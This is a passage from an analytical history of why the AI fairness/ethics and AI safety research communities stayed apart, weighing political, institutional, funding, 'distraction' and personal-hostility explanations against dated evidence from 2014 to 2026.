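All these cases also came after the fairness community began. Hardt and Barocas presented their 2014 workshop as a response to a White House review, not to any experience of their own. Exposure probably helps explain who joined the fairness community from about 2016 and why it took up face recognition. It does much less to explain why the two communities were separate in 2014, or why hardly any of the safety researchers who knew about these results used them.

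### Did both groups lean left?

What is known about effective altruists doesn't fit the simplest political account, which puts the fairness community on the left and the safety community on the right. In the movement's own surveys later in the decade, most respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and Open Philanthropy was funding criminal justice reform in the United States. Hutchinson and her colleague did claim members from "across the political spectrum". The evidence on fairness researchers is limited to scattered facts about individuals, such as Gebru's canvassing for Barack Obama in 2008. But even if nearly all fairness researchers were on the left, most effective altruists would have been on the same side.

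A narrower account survives this objection. People who vote for the same party can disagree about whether an unequal outcome is itself evidence of injustice, and about how far to trust companies and experts. In the United States in the 2010s, the first disagreement was often about "social justice". Alexander's reply to Matthews shows how closely this was related to the argument about AI. He opened with the "distress of the privileged", an idea from social justice writing that people who are used to getting their way experience equal treatment as oppression, and then turned it against critics of AI risk. He also complained that people thought he was violently opposed to social justice, although he had written several posts cautiously supporting it.

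His post drew 807 comments. Some early ones were about AI, but a long thread soon turned to affirmative action. One commenter complained of "statistical innumerates insisting that a disparity means discrimination". Others defended affirmative action, for example as a way to start building a minority middle class. At FAT/ML, by contrast, research began with disparities. Cathy O'Neil had approved of a method there because it amounted to affirmative action.

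Alexander wrote that a then-unpublished survey of his readers showed an almost perfectly even balance between left and right. He thought the comments seemed right-wing to people used to left-dominated discussions. If so, a fairness researcher from a law school might well have found the comments hostile, even if no one meant to keep her out.

These were readers of a popular blog, and many had nothing to do with AI research. The thread is evidence about where many people first heard about AI safety, not about what Russell or Steinhardt thought of discrimination. It suggests that politics could have discouraged contact between the two communities even without a left–right divide. To confirm this, someone would have to find a fairness researcher who said before 2020 that the politics of such places had kept her away from AI safety.

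### Institutions or better designs?

Crawford and Calo's article is the clearest statement of the institutional view from these years. They sorted the usual responses to worries about AI into three kinds: companies followed industry rules or fixed a product after an outcry, designers asked likely users about their values and built these into the product, and philosophers and commentators used thought experiments. They counted as thought experiments both the fear that a highly intelligent machine might rule or destroy humanity and the question of whom a self-driving car should hit if it has to hit someone. They called all three responses valuable but insufficient.

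Crawford and Calo proposed adding a "social-systems analysis", which would study how an AI system affected everyone involved, at every stage from its conception to its regulation, and could end in a decision not to build it. They applied the idea to a program that Chicago's police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the program made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to look into the history of the data, consult people in the neighbourhoods concerned, and ask whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

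Their medical example shows how the two communities could have diagnosed the same fault differently. A program learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It told doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The mistake arose in four steps:

1. Asthma patients were at high risk, so the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care.
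2. Because of this, they rarely appeared in the records as patients who had "required further care".
3. The program learned from those records that asthma patients seldom needed more care.
4. It therefore recommended sending home the patients who most needed to stay.

A safety researcher would see this as a machine that learned the wrong thing from a faulty proxy. The remedy could be to change what it predicts, or to have it flag patients unlike those in its records for human review. Crawford and Calo wanted to examine the hospital's guidelines and the insurance policies that had shaped the records. A programmer would need to know about the rule on intensive care to correct the proxy, but would still have to change the program. The two approaches complement each other here, which counts against the premise that people with different remedies have little use for each other's work.

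Crawford and Calo had also read some of the safety literature. Two of their ten references were to *Superintelligence* and a paper on a "red button" that would let people interrupt an AI system. Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford wrote the paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Safety researchers saw it as progress on a form of the corrigibility problem, which they considered basic, but Crawford and Calo mentioned it as an example of companies' efforts to avoid scrutiny, alongside Google's hasty correction after its photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas.

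This is a real difference in outlook, and it could have made cooperation unattractive, but it did not prevent contact. Three months after *Nature* published their article, both attended the Asilomar conference at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, which they had criticized.

The institutional difference was also weaker at the beginning, when FAT/ML was mostly about technical definitions of fairness. It grew later in the decade, when members of Google's Ethical AI team, for example, urged AI researchers to draw on critical race theory and question the industry's wish to build everything at a massive scale. If it had been the main obstacle, the mathematically minded fairness researchers of 2014 to 2016 should have had close ties to the safety community, but apart from a few people such as Adrian Weller, they did not. The growth of institutional criticism may help explain why the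 communities did not merge in 2018 or 2019.

On the safety side, critics mostly directed the charge of ignoring institutions at effective altruism as a form of philanthropy. *Lessons of effective altruism*, a 2016 review essay, judged the movement's approach better than impulsive giving but objected to its narrow focus on improving individuals' welfare. A donor who compares charities by their measurable benefit to each person will find it easier to value a bed net than a change in police procedure. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat, and found that claims to scientific and technical expertise were central to how effective altruists justified their giving. The researchers also note that critics have widely attacked the movement for "conservative political implications".

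MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) combined these complaints with those of Matthews. It reported charges of "white Western saviorism" and of preferring abstract mathematics to structural problems, and added that people made many of the same objections to the technology industry at large. By then critics were targeting longtermism and its rich donors, and the article appeared near the height of Sam Bankman-Fried's giving, so it can't show how fairness researchers saw the much poorer safety community of 2015.

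### Closeness to technology wealth

Both the safety and fairness communities were close to technology money. Matthews heard Musk speak about AI risk on Google's campus, and much of the safety community's income came from people who had made fortunes in software. On the fairness side, Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors of FAT/ML in 2016. By 2019 DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them in sponsoring FAT*, which Gebru was helping to organise. DeepMind also employed some of the best-known safety researchers, so for a time the same company supported both communities.

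Fairness researchers at Google have described how the company affected what they could publish. Google released its first research paper on fairness in machine learning in 2016, after managers spent months debating whether the company should discuss discrimination by software at all. Mitchell then wanted to publish a method for detecting smiles equally well on people of different races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly because they seemed harmless, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers, Simonite reports. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Google had watered down research results even before the dispute that ended her job there in December 2020. She wanted universities and conferences to reconsider how much money they took from large companies.

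These accounts support the premise that technology companies discouraged criticism of their products. They also weaken the claim that this divided the two communities, because the pressure they describe fell on fairness researchers. Safety researchers may have faced less pressure because, as the wealth argument assumes, their subject threatened no product. However, a company is unlikely to welcome a warning that its most ambitious project might kill everyone.

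Company researchers did publish criticism of existing products. *Gender Shades* came out while Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies it criticised. She had given her managers little warning, yet her laboratory put a newspaper report about the study on its homepage. A year later, Buolamwini and Raji reported that Amazon's face software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31% of the time but made no gender errors on lighter-skinned men. When an Amazon executive attacked their study, 25 AI researchers from Google, Microsoft and universities signed a letter defending it and calling on Amazon to stop selling the software to the police. The Google and Microsoft employees risked less by signing because Amazon was a competitor.

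Money may have influenced safety researchers more subtly. Someone who hoped for a grant from a technology billionaire might never have considered studying his company's products. That influence would leave no written record, so it can't be ruled out. But a simpler explanation for the gap, found in the donors' own papers, is that the donors thought the stakes in safety were far higher.

### The distraction argument

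Crawford and Calo's claim that fears about the future distract people from present harms became the most common objection to safety research. It also seems to explain the separation directly, because people have little reason to cooperate with those they think are drawing attention away from urgent problems. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers, officials, journalists and donors have limited attention and money for the risks of AI.
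2. When distant risks receive more of it, present harms receive less.
3. Present harms deserve it more, for instance because they are certain and already happening.

A safety researcher might accept that attention is limited and that the two subjects compete for it, but still reject the conclusion, because if distant risks are much larger, they should displace some other concerns. To answer this, Crawford and Calo would have had to compare the harms. But the premise that one subject takes attention from the other is a factual claim, which people can test without agreeing on which harms matter more.

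The distraction argument assumes that attention to distant risks reduces attention to present harms. If a newspaper prints ten more articles about superintelligence and therefore four fewer about biased software, present harms lose 0.4 articles for each one that distant risks gain. If the ten articles replace sports reports, present harms lose no coverage. If they make editors curious about AI in general, articles about bias could increase too. The effect could also vary by resource, so that distant risks take newspaper space from present harms but not research grants.

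Crawford and Calo wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate" about AI's effects on society. Even if that was true, the debate might not otherwise have been about courts and hospitals. They also wrote that the many researchers who dismissed the idea of a runaway superintelligence still supported using relatively untested AI systems in social institutions. Those researchers neglected present harms even though they weren't distracted by a distant one. A likelier cause is their enthusiasm for their own technology, which Crawford and Calo also mentioned.

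Attention to both safety and fairness grew over these years. Safety spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016 by Farquhar's estimates, and FAT/ML was also growing. Neither subject can have completely displaced the other, but fairness research might have grown faster without the competition. Competition for research money was probably weak, because few of the safety community's donors would have paid for fairness research instead. It may have been stronger at public events with a fixed number of hours, such as the White House symposia where Ariel Conn heard speakers make this argument.

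In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument on the public in survey experiments. Some participants read that AI might cause a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, so *k* was about zero for public worry. The experiments did not measure how officials spend their time or what editors print, and reading one short text is a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

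The experiments can show even less about anyone's motives before 2020, because people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A fairness researcher in 2016 may have avoided safety meetings because she thought they distracted the public, but an experiment nine years later can't show whether she did. Showing that would require letters, refused invitations or other statements from the time. The *Nature* article does show that two prominent people held this belief by October 2016. By then the communities had been separate for almost two years, and the belief did not keep either person away from Asilomar.

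## Personal hostility and memories shaped by 2023

The last of the six explanations is that members of the two communities disliked or distrusted one another enough to stay apart. Crawford and Calo's behaviour is evidence against this, because they criticised the safety community in print and then went to its conference. Anyone who first heard of the two communities in 2023 would find the explanation easy to believe, because by then some of their members were attacking each other in public.

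*Personal antagonism* here means hostility between named people that changed who worked with whom. A fairness researcher who turns down a joint grant because she despises the other applicant meets this definition, but one who only calls the fear of extinction far-fetched does not, because she is criticising a position. The hostility must have changed who worked together because dislike that changes nobody's choices can't have kept two communities apart. The people must be named because nobody can check a story about hostility between unnamed people.

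### What survives from 2014 to 2019

The best-known criticisms from these years do not meet the definition of personal hostility. Gebru's 2016 Facebook post named nobody in the safety community. Baum's remark that racial bias might matter little for the long-term future was about how to rank problems. Ben Hoffman accused OpenAI and Open Philanthropy of buying each other's approval, but both organisations were on the safety side.

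Personal antagonism before 2020 is undocumented, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because researchers seldom express dislike in published work. They are more likely to express it in an email or on Twitter, where, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two communities now argue openly. If a message from 2016 showed an organiser refusing to invite a particular person, it would be stronger evidence than all the published articles.

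The evidence of cordial contact is slightly better. Viktoriya Krakovna praised Crawford's keynote, and the Future of Life Institute published Hanna Wallach's comments on its website. Then in April 2019 a group of researchers held a workshop on how AI developers could back up their claims about their systems. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results a year later in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Technology companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them, and critics spoke of "ethics washing".

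This problem affected both communities, since neither could take a developer's word that a system was fair or safe. One of the ten recommendations was "bias and safety bounties", rewards for outsiders who discover that a system discriminates or behaves dangerously. Others were independent auditors, a shared record of AI incidents, and public money for computing power so academics could test companies' claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish bridging problems in this way from bridging communities or worldviews, which they think may not be feasible or desirable.

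*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had co-authors from more than 26 institutions, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020). They included Peter Eckersley, Adrian Weller, Gillian Hadfield, Carina Prunkl and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, most of whom had already done something to connect the two subjects. The project may have brought together people who already linked the two communities more than it introduced strangers. According to a note in the paper, some people became authors by attending the workshop or joining later discussions, and most did not necessarily endorse everything in it. The list of names shows that hostility did not stop these people from contributing to the same project, but it does not show how closely they worked together.

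### When the hostile camps appear in print

The first famous split, in December 2020, was between the fairness researcher Timnit Gebru and her employer, Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI group. She and six colleagues had written a paper, later known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They warned that this text over-represents racist and sexist views. Filtering out offensive words would not solve the problem, because it would also remove passages in which marginalised people reclaim slurs or describe themselves favourably.

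Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts what followed. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru offered to do so if the company revealed who had criticised it and made later reviews more transparent, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She then emailed a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and the next day she learned her job was over. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", and in 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her exit.

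This conflict between named people ended a working relationship. But Gebru's opponents were her managers, and the safety community plays no part in either account. That week's headlines in the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* collection are about Google, Gebru and the risks of language models.

In August 2022, the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) contrasted "AI ethics", the study of problems such as biased credit limits, with "AI alignment", the study of how to keep control of more powerful systems. Piper thought the two camps often worked on similar problems, but wrote that they "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Genetic Literacy Project reprinted the passage in *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022).

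Three months later the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, five months into a year's leave at OpenAI, gave a talk at his university titled *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He said that AI safety, AI ethics and AI alignment all sound like synonyms to an outsider, but that he "had to learn" that ethics and alignment "are two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film, whose names are almost identical. He also thought politics added to the hostility, because ethics people were almost all on the left and alignment people were often centrists or libertarians.

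Aaronson had known of the alignment community since about 2006 and had exchanged ideas with Eliezer Yudkowsky online. If its members had been openly feuding with fairness researchers since 2014, he might have noticed before 2022, though he had kept his distance from the movement and had no particular reason to follow fairness research.

### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did over 30,000 others eventually. On 31 March, Gebru, Emily Bender and the others who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" replied on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google.

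DAIR (2023) agreed with some of the Future of Life Institute's proposals, such as marking synthetic media. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI, a worry that Latanya Sweeney had raised in her FAT* keynote five years earlier. But they attributed the fear of "powerful digital minds" to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", and argued that the Future of Life Institute had ignored existing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. They also argued that describing a program as a mind misplaces responsibility, since the people who build it should answer for what it does. They wanted regulation to force companies to disclose how they trained their systems, and they wanted those most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

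In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic. According to Rolling Stone India, Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, objected that the people building the technology were presenting themselves as the only ones able to protect the public from it.

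Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the complaints that each side made about the other. These are some of the main ones, with replies partly from them and partly from Häggström:

| Complaint | Reply |
|---|---|
| Safety researchers give odds of catastrophe without evidence. | AI is improving unpredictably, and nobody knows how to keep powerful systems to human goals. |
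| Well-off white men with similar educations are setting priorities for everyone. | Extinction would kill people of every kind. |
| Distant risks take money and attention from people whom AI already harms. | Nobody has shown that one subject gains at the other's expense. |
| Ethics researchers ridicule the risk with phrases like "spicy autocorrect" and rarely refute it. | Safety researchers have not explained how AI would kill everyone. |
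| Working only on bias is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. | The harms are real now, and people have damaged their careers by raising them. |

Bristow and colleagues present these camps as stereotypes that shape the debate, and argue that many people fit neither. Members of both want stronger regulation and think that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously. But Bristow and colleagues also found that safety researchers think it much more likely that AI will escape human control. Safety researchers also tend to give equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

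Even in 2023, opponents could sign the same document. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* lists Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind among the signatories of a statement against AI harms. But Roytburg and Miller overstate the agreement when they cite "broad support" for the research moratorium as a sign of common ground, because Gebru and Bender strongly attacked the letter that proposed it.

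Hostility may also be a result of the separation. Bristow and colleagues observe that the two communities have different cultures and in many cases "have not substantively interacted", which makes it easier for them to talk past each other and raises the risk of animosity. The dates fit separation leading to hostility better than the reverse, since the communities were already separate in 2014 and the clearest reports of mutual dislike date from 2022.

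### Is the hostility one-sided?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mainly on the safety side, found that calls for the other side to be quiet came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention. The safety researchers he knew hardly ever complained about ethics researchers' work, only about being told that their own concerns were pernicious. From the safety side, he could cite little beyond comparisons like Hinton's and an occasional snide remark, such as a tweet by Yudkowsky from 28 December 2020.

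Hinton's comparison shows why ethics researchers might reject this conclusion. He told CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. When Rolling Stone India asked whether he stood by this, he again called a takeover the more serious threat but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Although he wasn't asking anyone to be quiet, researchers may lose funding and influence just as surely when their subject is called less serious as when it is called a distraction.

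Counting only demands for silence also leaves out other kinds of contempt. According to Bristow and colleagues, people on the safety side have dismissed algorithmic harms as "pet issues" and as arguments about status, and some have gloated over the media attention their own ideas received. People whose warnings already get prominent news coverage have little reason to ask anyone else to step back. Häggström also relied partly on conversations with safety researchers, who may speak more politely about ethics research to a mathematician than they do when making hiring decisions.

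He then offered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation, for why ethics researchers dismiss extinction. One was that they had so often opened their talks with jokes about science fiction that they came to believe the jokes. Another was that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that threatens everybody equally. He also blamed his own side for arguing about people millions of years from now, which may have made the risk sound less urgent than saying that everyone alive could die. Even so, an ethics researcher could fairly object that he was explaining why she held her view before he had shown it was wrong.

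All the hostile remarks Häggström cites date from 2020 or later. Before then, Crawford and Calo criticised fears about superintelligence, while Krakovna and *Concrete Problems* discussed fairness warmly. This fits his account of who criticises whom, but the evidence is only one article and a few friendly sentences. Baum's remark about racial bias is evidence against his account.

### How later quarrels change earlier events

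People can project a later quarrel onto the past through labels as well as memory. Once a quarrel is public, they use the labels for its two sides to sort individuals who did not have those labels before it. Even earlier silence can then look like conflict between the two camps.

Hinton's silence in 2020 is an example. Gebru said in 2023 that he was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. He told Rolling Stone India that he had never interacted with her at Google and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. In December 2020, he was a famous scientist staying out of a dispute at his company. His warnings about AI reached the front page of *The New York Times* only in May 2023, and after that his earlier silence could look like a safety advocate abandoning an ethics researcher. Gebru's complaint may be fair, but it is not evidence that two camps were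 fighting in 2020.

Careful writers can make small changes of this kind too. Häggström reports that Aaronson "confessed" to having believed, only months earlier, that AI ethics and AI safety meant more or less the same thing. In his own transcript, Aaronson said that the terms sound like synonyms to an outsider, and the communities he described as despising each other were ethics and *alignment*. He discussed both under the heading "What Is AI Safety?", which suggests that he used "safety" for the wider subject. Häggström's account, written within nineteen months, used it for only one of the two communities.

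Accounts of how long the conflict has existed have also changed. In an early version of their article, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Bristow and colleagues called it "nascent". By September 2024, they wrote that the tensions had "been present for several years". Both can be true if mild tension came first and people only later made it part of their identity. But a reader who sees only the later version could easily assume that the quarrel goes back to the beginning.

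### Did one field split in two?

The founding dates suggest that the two fields had separate origins, as Bender argued when she objected to the word "schism". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives a similar history, in which AI safety took its ideas from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work on existential risk, while AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society. Both also have distant roots in technology ethics and safety engineering, but so do many other fields.

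Some evidence from before 2020 supports the idea of a common origin. The label "AI ethics" appeared on the Puerto Rico programme, and the White House put fairness and safety under one chapter heading. Those documents show that people could think of the subjects together, but not that there was a single group of researchers who later divided.

### Were the groups always hostile?

Some criticism predates 2020, including the *Nature* article and, according to Ariel Conn, remarks by speakers at the White House symposia that distant risks were a distraction. But several datable events are evidence against the stronger claim that the communities were always hostile. Crawford, Calo and Meredith Whittaker attended Asilomar at the Future of Life Institute's invitation. Amodei and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that they strongly supported research on fairness, and people with ties to both subjects took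 part in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

There is hardly any sign that the two groups knew each other well enough in 2014 to be hostile. Some antagonism may have gone unrecorded, since people can hide dislike behind good manners at a conference, and Crawford may have gone to Asilomar to argue. If such antagonism mattered, it was probably in the late 2010s, after some members of the two groups had met.

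### Does one ideology explain the safety community?

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The older movements hoped that technology would transform human beings, produce superhuman intelligence or carry minds into space. "Rationalism" here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings. According to Häggström's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that both the safety community and the people who want to build AI as fast as possible have their roots in these movements, which they connect to eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world.

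To explain the separation, the argument needs four premises:

1. Many founders and funders of safety research came from these movements.
2. The movements share a goal, which is a future transformed by superhuman AI, and a discredited ancestry.
3. Safety researchers chose their subject because of that goal.
4. Fairness researchers stayed away because they recognised the ideology and rejected it.

Documents from before 2020 support the first premise well. MIRI began as the Singularity Institute and ran the Singularity Summit, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was close to effective altruism. OpenAI's founders wanted to build advanced AI, not prevent it, which also supports the claim of a shared goal. Häggström says that until about 2022 safety researchers mostly avoided proposing to slow AI down because they feared sounding like Luddites.

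The premise about motives is much weaker. Jacob Steinhardt's reasons in 2015 included cyber-attacks and mass unemployment, and Stuart Russell's centre studied how machines could learn what people want. Someone can have either concern without caring about space colonies or the far future. As for the fourth premise, Crawford and Calo objected to thought experiments about superintelligence, not to an ideology behind them. The phrase "dangerous ideology" comes from the DAIR reply of 2023.

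Critics have also attacked the reasoning itself. Some in effect told the "Ethics" camp imagined by Bristow and colleagues that it was treating distinct ideas as one, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe. A common intellectual ancestry also predicts little about what people want now, since it is attributed both to those who would pause AI development and to those who would speed it up. Torres replies that the two groups will join forces as soon as safety researchers think alignment is solved. Häggström rejects the thesis but concedes that this reply has some support, because the heads of the leading laboratories endorse safety while racing to build more powerful systems.

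He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's comparison without its last fourteen words, in which Hinton called for urgent action on bias. If he is right, they left out the part that least fit their account.

### Did people raise safety in order to distract?

Some critics have accused people of warning about extinction in order to draw attention away from present harms, which is a stronger claim than saying the warnings have that effect. Häggström calls this accusation a conspiracy theory and traces it to the days after the extinction statement. One of his examples is a June 2023 *Atlantic* article titled "AI doomerism is a decoy".

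The dates make it very implausible that the founders of the safety community were trying to distract people from fairness research. Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000, before there was a fairness community. In 2014, Bostrom had no product to protect, and Hardt remembers that most of the AI field considered fairness research silly, so hardly anyone needed a distraction from it.

It is harder to judge whether companies promoted safety research to draw attention away from fairness. Google announced *Concrete Problems* on its research blog in June 2016. Google's first paper on fairness came out the same year, but only after managers had hesitated for months. This fits a company that was more comfortable discussing hypothetical cleaning robots than its own products. But it doesn't show that Google promoted one subject to hide the other, and *Concrete Problems* also said that fairness mattered.

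The motive is easier to imagine in 2023, when the heads of AI companies were warning of extinction while governments drafted laws. Rolling Stone India cites a report in *Time* that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI legislation that year. But a pause in training would have cost the largest companies a great deal, and their leaders did not sign the letter that proposed it, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. In any case, evidence about these leaders' motives in 2023 would be of little use in judging MIRI or the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

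### The camps in 2026

Press accounts soon went beyond two camps. By September 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three. With a third camp, people disagreed about who was allied with whom. In a public debate that June, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued alongside Yann LeCun, an opponent of heavy regulation, that AI posed no existential risk. Bengio and Max Tegmark took the other side. Häggström would group ethics and safety together against the *accelerationists*, who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions, while Torres groups safety with the accelerationists.

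In September 2026, Amodei's call for a slowdown prompted a new round of guides to the debate. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts people by whether they want to slow AI down, speed it up or do something in between. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* similarly divides them into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. Researchers who study bias and those who study extinction risk could easily fall into the same group, since both tend to want more restrictions on companies.

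Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) still treats AI ethics as a separate camp, but as one of six. The others are accelerationists and the "tech right", the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, and people who regard AI as a normal technology. It distinguishes safetyists, who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who provide the money. Yet it lists Yudkowsky, who has spent decades on research and campaigning, as an effective altruist.

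These categories don't fit 2015. The safety community then included both the researchers and the funders whom Texas Public Radio separates. Some issues have also moved between categories. Steinhardt listed autonomous weapons among large-scale risks in 2015, while the 2026 guide lists them as an AI ethics concern.
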